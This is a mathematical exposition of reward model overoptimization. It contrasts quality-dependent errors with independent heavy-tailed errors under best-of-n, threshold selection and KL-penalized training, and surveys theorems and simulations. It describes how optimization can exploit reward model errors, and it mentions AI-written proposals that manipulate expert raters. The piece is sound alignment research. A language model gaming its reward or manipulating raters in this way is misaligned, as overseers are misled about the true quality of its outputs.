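# Reward Model Overoptimization: Errors That Depend on Quality versus Independent Heavy-Tailed Errors

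## Reward models, their errors and overoptimization

Reward model overoptimization can occur when developers optimize a language model for a score that stands in for real quality. The score comes from a reward model, a program that learns from human judgments to give each output a number. Raising the score usually improves the outputs at first. Past some point, further optimization can keep raising the score while the quality of the outputs falls.

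Researchers have two explanations for the fall. The first is that the reward model's errors depend on how good an output is. For example, poor outputs may get more erratic scores than good ones, and so receive most of the highest scores. The second is that the errors are independent of quality, but a few are so large that they alone determine which outputs score highest.

### Training a reward model

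People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The standard training procedure takes advantage of this by having annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In an example from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change.

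Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and fit it to many such choices. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

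Adding the same constant to every response's score changes none of these probabilities, so the score has no natural zero. The data also don't record why an annotator chose a response. The annotator in the example may have liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length, so a reward model that favours caution fits that comparison as well as one that favours accuracy. Annotators also disagree, and their comparisons cover only a small part of what a language model can write. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the learned reward as a surrogate, and warn that a language model trained on it may drift away from familiar outputs and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

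### Quality, score and error

Write V for the true quality of an output by the standard the developers care about, U for the proxy score from the reward model, and X for the error. Then

U = V + X.

This holds by definition, because X is U − V. The substantive assumptions are about how V and X vary together across the outputs of the base policy, the language model before optimization. The average V of those outputs is the baseline.

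Scores and quality must be on a common scale before it makes sense to ask whether a reward model's error depends on quality. A model whose score was always exactly twice the quality V would rank outputs perfectly, but its error, the score minus V, would equal V and so depend completely on quality.

### Three models of optimization

The simplest model of optimization keeps only the base-policy outputs whose score U is at least t. Raising t means optimizing harder, and E[V | U ≥ t] is the average quality V of the outputs that remain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, suggest that this model could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The model is also convenient for proofs.

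Best-of-n, a method used in practice, draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The share u of base-policy outputs that score below the chosen one has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores. A defect confined to that 1% can therefore matter a great deal while barely changing any average over all outputs. Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the top of the scale would make the largest errors far larger without changing any selection.

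Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved a policy by the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of new to old output probabilities over the new policy's outputs. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n−1)/n, in natural logarithms, which is 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had given it as the exact value. In their counterexample, the base policy has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one. Using a threshold to keep the top 1/64 of outputs gives a divergence of log 64, or 4.16, a little more than best-of-64.

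Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the language model itself. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(new policy, base policy),

where β sets the price of drifting from the base policy. The ideal solution multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β means harder optimization. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution.

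All three models reweight the base policy's outputs by a factor that never decreases as the score rises, and none of them uses V. Whether quality improves depends entirely on which outputs get high scores, and that depends on X.

### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how fast P(X > x), the probability that a variable X exceeds x, shrinks as x grows. X is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. It is light-tailed if the probability falls at least exponentially fast.

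| Distribution | P(X > x) for large x | Chance of passing 5 after passing 4 | Chance of passing 41 after passing 40 | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | roughly e^(−x²/2) | 0.009 | below 10^−17 | light |
| Laplace, scale 1 | ½e^(−x) | 0.37 | 0.37 | light |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | proportional to x^−3 | 0.55 | 0.93 | heavy |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | x^−3 | 0.51 | 0.93 | heavy |

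With Gaussian error, each additional point of error reduces the probability of finding such an output by a larger factor than the last. With Laplace error, the borderline case, each point reduces it by the same factor. With Student-t or Pareto error, once the error is very large, another point barely reduces the probability.

Some theorems require subexponentiality, a slightly stronger property than heavy tails. A variable X is subexponential if, for two independent copies X₁ and X₂, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. The larger of two copies exceeds a high x about twice as often as one copy does, so the condition means that a huge sum almost always comes from one huge term. Student-t, Pareto and log-normal variables are subexponential, as are variables with tails like e^(−√x).

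A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so the reward model's errors on them have a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

Papers on reward models use "correlated" for three different relationships. One is between the proxy score U and quality V. Every useful reward model has some correlation of this kind, and it is a poor guide to the danger of overoptimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when error and quality are independent, the correlation of U with V is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. A correlation of 0.9 thus means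 that the error's variance is about 23% of quality's, whether the error is Gaussian or Student-t.

The errors of several reward models can also depend on each other. If two models both overrate long answers, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error. But if length is independent of quality, so is the shared error.

The dispute over overoptimization concerns how error relates to quality. The error X is quality-dependent if any part of its distribution, such as its mean, spread or tail, changes with quality V. Linear correlation is one form of dependence, but error can depend on quality without it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so its correlation with quality is exactly zero. Only the tail changes, with the error's density falling off roughly as x^−5 for the best outputs and closer to x^−4 for the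 worst. Selecting ever higher scores then drives average quality to minus infinity, because the worst outputs are the most likely to have extreme errors.

### Four combinations

Crossing dependence with tails gives four cases.

| | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of quality** | With Gaussian or Laplace error, quality keeps rising or levels off | Quality can rise and then sink back to the baseline |
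| **Dependent on quality** | Quality can fall, even below the baseline | Quality can fall below the baseline, in the worst case without limit |

The independent-error explanation belongs in the upper right cell. It requires error with a heavy tail and quality with a sufficiently lighter one. The quality-dependent explanation covers the whole lower row, and the lower left cell isolates it because no heavy tail contributes there. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives an example. Correct and incorrect answers both get Gaussian scores, but the correct ones have a higher average and the incorrect ones a wider spread. As n grows, best-of-n first improves because of the averages, then gets worse because of the spreads.

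Dependence between quality and error is not enough on its own to make quality fall. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the two be jointly Gaussian with any correlation. As long as quality varies more than error, selecting for a higher score raises quality indefinitely.

The boundary between the table's two lower cells is less firm than it looks. In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, quality follows an exponential distribution, the error pooled across quality levels follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and average quality falls to its minimum of zero as selection tightens. But at any single level of quality above zero, the error has a light tail, provided the pooled error has a finite mean. The pooled tail is heavy because the spread of the error grows without bound as quality approaches zero. Someone who measured only the pooled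 tail might conclude that independent, heavy-tailed error caused the fall in quality, when dependence caused all of it.

These cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort such failures into four kinds, two of which matter here. In the regressional kind, selecting for a proxy also selects for the noise in it. They model the proxy as the goal plus Gaussian noise, which is the upper left cell, and the independent-error explanation replaces the Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed noise. In the extremal kind, selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, either because the proxy came from a simplified fit to ordinary cases or because a different process governs the extreme ones. Quality-dependent error in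 a reward model is often of this kind, but not always. In the example of Yano and colleagues, the same two Gaussians apply at every score, so the relation between proxy and goal does not break down at the extreme.

### The dispute

The disagreement took shape on the forum LessWrong, where Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa published *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* in May 2023. They had in mind a plan to have AI systems write alignment research and to keep whatever human experts rate highly. In this setting, V is the real merit of a proposal, U is its rating and X is the rater's mistake. They assumed that X is independent of V and modelled optimization as a threshold on U. They announced the result in the upper right cell: if mistakes are heavy-tailed and merit has lighter tails, the proposals that pass an extreme threshold are on average no better than random ones. They called this catastrophic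 Goodhart, although under independence the selected proposals can't be worse on average than random ones, because a better proposal needs less luck to pass any given threshold.

Thomas and Kwa wrote that both assumptions fail in practice. Training is not the same as applying a threshold. They also thought that errors are not independent of merit, because ambitious plans vary more in merit and are harder to judge, although some very good work, such as a formal proof, may be easier to check. They left readers to show, as an exercise, that without independence selection can be worse than random even if the rater is unbiased at every level of merit.

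Critics also questioned the assumption that error is independent of quality. One reviewer of the post called it implausible because people usually worry about proxies that work in familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people until the world fills up with lifelike dummies. Similarly, an expert's good opinion of a proposal is informative until the proposal contains skilled manipulation, and the reviewer did not expect the effect of that manipulation to resemble independent noise "at all". Another commenter thought dependence between error and quality was much more likely than heavy tails to cause catastrophic failure.

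The defence in the comments was that some features, such as a solution to a real technical problem, raise a plan's rating by making the plan better, while others, such as impressive vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. Treating the two as separate and additive is reasonable for a toy model. One of the post's two authors also granted that the extremal kind of failure was probably more important overall, but others had already formalized it, and the post aimed to show that optimization can fail even when error and quality are unrelated.

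In their 2024 paper, which grew out of the post, Kwa and colleagues came somewhat closer to the critics' position. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not produce the overoptimization that other researchers had measured. They thought this overoptimization probably occurred because error depended on quality, but said the other researchers' reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they examined.

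## Selecting responses when the error is independent of quality

If a reward model's error is independent of quality, a high score is still evidence that an answer is good, because a good answer needs a smaller upward error than a bad one to reach the same score. The strength of that evidence depends on the tail of the error distribution.

### Good and bad answers

Suppose that half of a model's answers are good, with quality V = 1, and half are bad, with V = 0, so the baseline is 0.5. The reward model adds an error X from the same distribution to both kinds. An answer that scores 4 is then either a good answer with an error of 3 or a bad answer with an error of 4. If p is the density of the error, the chance that an answer with score s is good is

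P(V = 1 | U = s) = p(s − 1) / (p(s − 1) + p(s)).

With Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, an error of 3 is about 33 times as likely as an error of 4, so the answer is good with probability 0.97. With Laplace error of scale 1, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely, and the probability is 0.73. With Student-t error and 3 degrees of freedom, it is 2.5 times as likely, and the probability is 0.71. The Laplace and Student-t probabilities are close at this score but diverge as the score rises.

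| Score | Chance of a good answer, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The three errors have different variances (1, 2 and 3), so whether each column rises or falls matters more than the size of its values. In the Student-t column, the chance peaks at 0.76, at a score of about 2.3, and then falls towards the baseline. A good answer scores 20 with an error of 19, and a bad one with an error of 20. The first error is only slightly more likely than the second, so a score of 20 barely distinguishes the two answers.

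Best-of-n therefore shows the same rise and fall. For Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best n is 11, where the selected answer is good a little over 72% of the time. That share falls to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. Tripling the size of the errors makes the gain smaller but leaves the best n at 11.

Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-n by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring incorrect one. Under independent error, both groups draw from the same error distribution, and each correct answer gets one extra point. The effect of that point depends on its size relative to the typical gap between the largest errors in a sample. With Gaussian error, the gap shrinks as n grows, so the extra point eventually determines which answer is selected. With Laplace error, the gap stays the same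 size. With this Student-t error, the gap grows roughly as the cube root of n, and the extra point stops mattering.

### The hazard slope

Gui and colleagues express the difference between these cases through the hazard slope of the error,

ψ(x) = −d/dx log p(x),

the rate at which the log-density falls as the error gets larger. Explaining a high score by good quality rather than bad saves one unit of error, and the hazard slope measures how much more likely that saving makes the explanation. In the 0-or-1 example, the log-odds that an answer is good are the log-odds at the baseline plus the area under ψ between s − 1 and s.

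For Gaussian error with variance σ², ψ(x) = x/σ², which grows without limit. For Laplace error with scale b, ψ(x) = 1/b at every positive x. For Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, ψ(x) = (ν + 1)x / (ν + x²), which rises until x = √ν and then falls towards zero.

The theorem that Gui and colleagues proved covers any quality that lies between a finite minimum and maximum. If the hazard slope tends to a limit λ, then as the score s rises,

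E[V | U = s] → E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The right-hand side is the average quality of the base policy's outputs after weighting each by e^(λV). If λ is infinite, all the weight falls on the best quality available, so average quality approaches the maximum. If λ is positive and finite, average quality levels off between the baseline and the maximum. If λ = 0, every output has the same weight, and average quality returns to the baseline. Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows, because the selected response's score keeps rising.

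If the error is independent of quality and its density is log-concave, meaning that the slope of the log density never increases, then expected quality never falls as the score rises. This holds across the whole range of scores and for any distribution of quality. Gaussian and Laplace errors both have log-concave densities. If the error density is not log-concave, expected quality falls over some range of scores for at least one distribution with only two quality levels.

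Best-of-n can approach its limit very slowly or very quickly as n grows. With exponential tails, the gap to the limit shrinks geometrically in n. With Gaussian error in the 0-or-1 example, the chance of picking a bad answer falls roughly as e^(−√(2 log n)/σ), which is slower than any power of n. With Student-t error, the remaining gain over the baseline eventually shrinks as n^(−1/ν), so quality returns to the baseline sooner when the tails are heavier.

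### Tests on synthetic scores

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 to see how much of this appears at practical values of n. They drew quality from a uniform distribution with standard deviation 1 and added independent Gaussian, Laplace or Student-t error. For each kind of error, they tested six overall correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, with 20,000 sets of candidates per setting.

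| Error | Result up to n = 512 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Quality kept rising at every correlation |
| Laplace | Quality levelled off, with no statistically clear fall |
| Student-t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | Quality rose and then clearly fell at every correlation |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | On the boundary between rising and falling |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | Quality kept rising at every correlation |

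The last row is consistent with the theorem because Student-t error is heavy-tailed at any number of degrees of freedom, and the fall occurs beyond the range of the simulation. At n = 512, the factor n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.08 for 2.5. Someone choosing among a few hundred responses could treat the error with 30 degrees of freedom as Gaussian without losing anything.

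A better reward model delayed the drop in quality and made it smaller, but did not eliminate it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at n = 12 and had dropped by half a standard deviation by n = 512. At a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 32 and dropped by 0.30 standard deviations. With 6 degrees of freedom and the same correlation of 0.95, it peaked at n = 128 and dropped by only 0.02 standard deviations.

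The distribution of quality also mattered. Of the 48 settings with independent error, 24 showed a clear fall when quality was uniform, 28 when it was 0 or 1, and 17 when it was Gaussian. Gaussian quality has no maximum, so the theorem for bounded quality does not apply, and very high scores can come from high quality as well as from large errors.

Even very rare heavy-tailed errors change the eventual outcome. Suppose one output in a million gets a Student-t error and all others get Gaussian errors. The Student-t errors eventually dominate the extreme scores, so quality must return to the baseline as n grows. Yet Gui and colleagues' bound implies that at n = 1,000 the rare errors change average quality by at most 0.1% of the range between the worst and best outputs. Even a smoothly rising measured curve therefore cannot rule out a decline at larger n.

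### Quality with no upper limit

Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about thresholds without assuming that quality is bounded. Both theorems require X and V to be independent and V to have a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 gives the return to the baseline. It requires X to be subexponential and V to have a sufficiently lighter tail, in the sense that for some p > 1,

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

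Then E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as the threshold t rises. The proof compares the distribution of V among the selected outputs with its distribution among all outputs. Relative to outputs with V = 0, selection multiplies the weight of outputs with quality v by P(X > t − v) / P(X > t). Kwa and colleagues choose a function h(t) that grows without limit, but so slowly that lowering the bar for X by h(t) hardly changes the chance of clearing it. They then split the outputs by quality:

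- **V below −h(t).** Such outputs become ever rarer as h(t) grows, and selection makes them rarer still.
- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** The weights are all close to 1, so the distribution of V keeps its shape. Nearly all of the average comes from here.
- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** These outputs pass only if V and X are both large. A huge sum of subexponential variables almost always comes from one huge term, so this is rare enough to ignore, even though V may be nearly as large as t.
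- **V above t − h(t).** Quality alone almost clears the threshold. Because V has the lighter tail, by more than a factor of t, such outputs add almost nothing to the average.

In the 0-or-1 example with Student-t error, 67% of outputs that score at least 4 are good, compared with 54% of those that score at least 20.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. It assumes that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, which holds for Gaussian error, and that quality has no upper bound. Average quality among the selected outputs then rises without limit as the threshold t rises. For any level c, an output with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold, while an output with V above c + 1 passes with any error above t − c − 1. As t rises, the first event becomes far less likely than the second. However rare outputs above c + 1 are, they therefore come to far outnumber those below c among the outputs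 that pass, and average quality eventually exceeds c, whatever c is.

Neither theorem covers errors with exponential tails, for which the ratio in Theorem 6 tends to a constant between 0 and 1. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, worked out one such case for best-of-n, using Gumbel noise, a skewed bell-shaped distribution with an exponential upper tail. If quality is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², and the noise has scale b, average quality levels off at μ + s²/b as n grows. In a simulation with μ = 0 and s = 1, average quality at n = 16,384 was 1.00 for b = 1 and 1.96 for b = 0.5, where the predicted limits are 1 and 2. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, quality kept growing, from 1.45 at n = 32 to 2.16 at n = 512 and 2.92 at n = 32,768.

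Li also points out that Theorem 5 concerns thresholds, and expects, without proving it, that best-of-n behaves the same way. This can be proved by treating best-of-n as a threshold rule whose threshold is the second-highest of the n scores. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from all possible outputs that score above it. The second-highest score rises without limit as n grows, so if average quality above a high threshold returns to the baseline, the average quality of best-of-n does too.

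Kwa and colleagues' simulations of best-of-n, with n up to 65,536, fit this. They drew quality from a Gaussian or a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, and gave it twice the standard deviation of the error wherever the error had one. With Gaussian error, quality rose throughout. With log-normal error or Student-t error with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, quality rose at first and, in five of the six combinations of error and quality distributions, began to fall around n = 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, which combined Student-t error with 5 degrees of freedom and Student-t quality, the peak came far later. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably improved quality.

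### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the same model using the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring fraction α of outputs. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero as α shrinks, and strong if it becomes negative.

When the error is exponential and quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the result is the weak form. Above a certain score threshold, the correlation between score and quality is exactly zero and average quality is constant. If the errors average 0.1, for example, average quality levels off at 0.90. When error and quality are both Gaussian, the correlation also tends to zero, though extremely slowly, but average quality keeps rising. As selection tightens, the surviving scores bunch together just above the threshold, and differences among them explain less and less of the remaining variation in quality.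 Selection can therefore still raise average quality while the correlation among the top outputs tends to zero.

The strong form appears when quality is uniform and the error follows a power law, with density proportional to x^(−β) and β > 3. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain it through overshoot. A power-law error that exceeds a high level x exceeds it by x/(β − 2) on average, so larger errors overshoot by more. An output with low quality needs a larger error to pass the threshold m, and if it passes, it tends to land further above it. For an output with quality v, the expected score after passing is

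m + (m − v)/(β − 2),

which falls as v rises. Among the survivors, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse outputs. The correlation can reach about −1/2 when β is near 4, even if the error is small overall, provided that selection is tight enough. In one of their examples the score has an overall correlation with quality above 0.99, but average quality still rises, drops sharply and returns to its value without any selection.

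"Strong" thus means that further selection gives worse outputs than stopping earlier, not that the selected outputs are worse than the base policy's.

For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that keeping less than a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, this means keeping at least a third. Simulations by Gui and colleagues suggest that this rule is often far too cautious. At the same correlation, even with their heaviest-tailed error, quality improved until n = 32, which corresponds to keeping roughly the top 3%.

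### When quality has the heavier tail

If quality has a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly come from extreme quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that, for power laws, the correlation between score and quality among the top outputs approaches 1. This might happen in a search for rare breakthroughs, if the best results are enormously better than ordinary ones and the scorer's errors are less extreme.

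An error X with a heavier tail than quality V is not always enough to bring average quality back to the baseline. Suppose P(V > t) falls as t^(−a) and P(X > t) as t^(−b), with a larger than b. Among outputs that pass a threshold t, the share that pass because of extreme quality is proportional to t^(−(a − b)). Each of those outputs has a quality of at least about t, so they add an amount proportional to t^(1 − (a − b)) to the average.

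| Tail exponents | Average quality as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| a < b (quality has the heavier tail) | Rises without limit, and nearly all selected outputs are excellent |
| b < a < b + 1 | Rises without limit, though nearly all selected outputs are ordinary |
| a = b + 1 | Levels off above the baseline |
| a > b + 1 | Returns to the baseline |

This is why Theorem 5 requires a power p greater than 1. In the second row, a typical selected output is no better than a random one, but the rare successes are large enough to raise the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation among the top outputs turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. Their formula supports this only when the exponents differ by more than one, because the constant they describe as positive changes sign when the difference is exactly one.

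### Why quality cannot fall below the baseline

In every case so far, average quality has stayed at or above the baseline. Independence guarantees this whatever the tails.

Let w(u) be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output with score u. Keeping only outputs that score at least t gives w(u) = 0 for u < t and w(u) = 1/P(U ≥ t) for u ≥ t. Best-of-n gives w(u) = n·F(u)^(n−1), where F(u) is the share of base-policy outputs that score below u. Both factors average 1 over the base policy and never decrease as u rises.

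Now fix the quality at v and average the factor over the error:

g(v) = E[w(v + X)].

For a threshold, g(v) is P(X ≥ t − v) / P(U ≥ t). For best-of-n, it is n times the probability that an output of quality v beats n − 1 random rivals. Raising v raises the score for every possible value of X. Since X has the same distribution at every v, g never decreases. Average quality after selection is then

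E[V·w(U)] = E[V·g(V)] = E[V] + Cov(V, g(V)).

To find the sign of the covariance, let V′ be a second, independent draw of quality. Then

Cov(V, g(V)) = ½·E[(V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′))].

The two brackets never have opposite signs, because the output with higher quality also has at least as high a value of g. The covariance is therefore zero or positive, so average quality after selection is at least the baseline, E[V].

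In the 0-or-1 example with Student-t error and a threshold of 20, g is about 1.08 for good answers and 0.92 for bad ones. The covariance is 0.04, so 54% of the selected answers are good, as found earlier. At higher thresholds, both values of g approach 1 and the covariance approaches zero but never becomes negative.

The argument holds whatever the tail of the error, as long as quality has a finite mean. It also holds for any increasing function of V in place of V, so selection cannot increase the share of outputs below any given level of quality. KL-penalized training also cannot lower average quality below the baseline if it reaches its ideal solution, because that solution reweights outputs by a factor that rises with the score. Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore make average quality rise and then fall back to the baseline, but a true average below the baseline requires a different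 explanation.

The floor holds when selection favours higher scores throughout, but it can fail within a single band of scores. Suppose that the error in the 0-or-1 example is 10 for one answer in ten and 0 for the rest. Every answer that scores exactly 10 is then bad, even though the error is independent of quality. Selecting all answers that score at least 10 also includes those that score 11, which are all good, and half of the selected answers are then good, the same as the baseline.

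The guarantee also depends on which outputs are compared. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so if error is independent of quality within each prompt, the guarantee holds for each prompt and for the average across prompts, even if the reward model is much noisier on some prompts than on others. Selecting with a single threshold across all prompts lacks this guarantee, because most of the selected answers would come from the prompts with the noisiest scores. If the answers to those prompts are generally poor, average quality could fall below the baseline.

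## Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

With heavy-tailed error, KL-penalized training may have no optimal policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, except that a tiny share of its outputs get enormous scores. If quality is light-tailed, average quality stays close to the base policy's.

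### A tiny share of enormous errors

Their Theorem 1 concerns distributions in general. Start with a heavy-tailed variable X that has a finite mean, and let p be the probability that X exceeds some high value t. Now raise that probability to q = c/t, where c is a constant. To do this, multiply the probability of everything above t by q/p, and shrink the probability of everything else by a common factor. The mean of X rises by

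(q − p) · (E[X | X > t] − E[X | X ≤ t]).

Values above t average more than t, so for large t the gain is at least about (c/t) · t = c. The KL divergence is

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The term after the plus sign is negative whenever q is larger than p, so dropping it gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. The remaining term is at most (c/t) · log(1/p) once t exceeds c. If X is heavy-tailed, then for any a > 0, p exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough, so log(1/p) is less than at and the KL divergence is less than a·c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the mean stays raised by at least about c.

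The same formula gives the price of the move for other tails.

| P(X > t) for large t | Approximate KL cost of moving probability c/t above t | As t grows |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−t²/2), roughly Gaussian | ct/2 | Grows without limit |
| e^(−t/b), exponential | c/b | Stays constant |
| e^(−√t) | c/√t | Goes to zero |
| t^−3, Pareto | 2c · log t / t | Goes to zero |

A Pareto error with P(X > t) = t^−3 for t ≥ 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and its values above t average 1.5t. Under the base policy, one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such outputs to 1% adds about 0.01 × 1,500 = 15 to the mean error. The KL divergence from the base policy is then 0.01 · log(10^7) + 0.99 · log(0.99), or about 0.15 nats (using natural logarithms).

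| Threshold t | New probability above t | Gain in mean error | KL cost in nats | Most that a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1 could gain at this cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |

If the new probability above t shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, for example as t^−0.8, the gain in mean error grows without limit as t increases, instead of staying at 15, while the KL divergence still approaches zero. At t = 10^12, the gain is about 377 and the KL divergence is about 0.000000015 nats.

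### Why light tails prevent this

The last column of the table comes from a bound that holds for every policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short derivation. It begins with a general inequality: for any s > 0, a policy that shifts the mean of X by Δ satisfies

s·Δ ≤ KL + log E[e^(s(X − μ))],

where μ is the base policy's mean of X, and the expectation on the right is also over the base policy. If X is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the last term is s²σ²/2. Dividing by s and choosing the s that makes the bound smallest gives

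Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

A Gaussian error reaches this limit when the policy slides the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and noted that no training algorithm can beat it. For rewards with exponential-type tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. This is consistent with the exponential row above, where each additional unit of gain requires the same amount of KL divergence.

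The bound applies separately to the score, the error and the quality, so it holds whether or not error and quality are independent.

If X is heavy-tailed, E[e^(s(X − μ))] is infinite for every s > 0, and the inequality puts no limit on Δ. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, showed that a generalized version of this exponential average exactly determines how tightly a divergence restricts a shift in means, so a better proof would not produce a limit. Other divergences can restrict the shift more tightly. In the Pareto example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence, which averages squared probability ratios, of about 100,000.

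Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a policy with limited KL divergence can shift the mean of any light-tailed variable only by a limited amount, and that the possible shift goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

### From distributions to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Theorem 3 shows that it can carry out the construction this way.

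1. Reweight complete texts by a factor that depends only on their scores, as in Theorem 1. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and old distributions over texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores.
2. For each possible beginning of a text, give every next token the probability it has among the reweighted texts that start this way. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives back its reweighted probability.
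3. The KL divergence over complete texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If the sum is tiny, so is the average per token.

The proof requires that each chosen token fully determines the resulting text and that the score depends only on the finished text. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores meets both conditions. An agent in an unpredictable environment may not, because it can't control chance events.

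Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3 for the case where quality is light-tailed but errors make the score heavy-tailed. By Theorem 3, there are policies whose average score goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero. By Theorem 2, the average quality of these policies ends up no higher than the baseline.

How far quality can fall depends on how bad the worst outputs are. If every answer has quality 0 or 1, moving 1% of the probability changes average quality by at most 0.01. But if quality has a heavy lower tail and some terrible outputs get enormous scores, the same construction can lower average quality by any amount with almost no KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on these results, gives no guarantee about quality when quality itself is heavy-tailed. The post also says that independence, which Theorems 1 to 3 don't assume, is probably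 the weakest assumption of the earlier threshold result.

### Independent light-tailed error

Since U = V + X, the factor e^(U/β) by which the ideal policy reweights each output equals e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Let f be the density of quality and g the density of error under the base policy. If the two are independent, their joint density under the ideal policy is

[f(v) · e^(v/β) / E[e^(V/β)]] · [g(x) · e^(x/β) / E[e^(X/β)]].

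The bracket for quality doesn't contain the error, so at a given β, quality has the same distribution as it would if the reward model made no errors. Only the KL divergence differs, because it is now the sum of a part due to quality and a part due to error.

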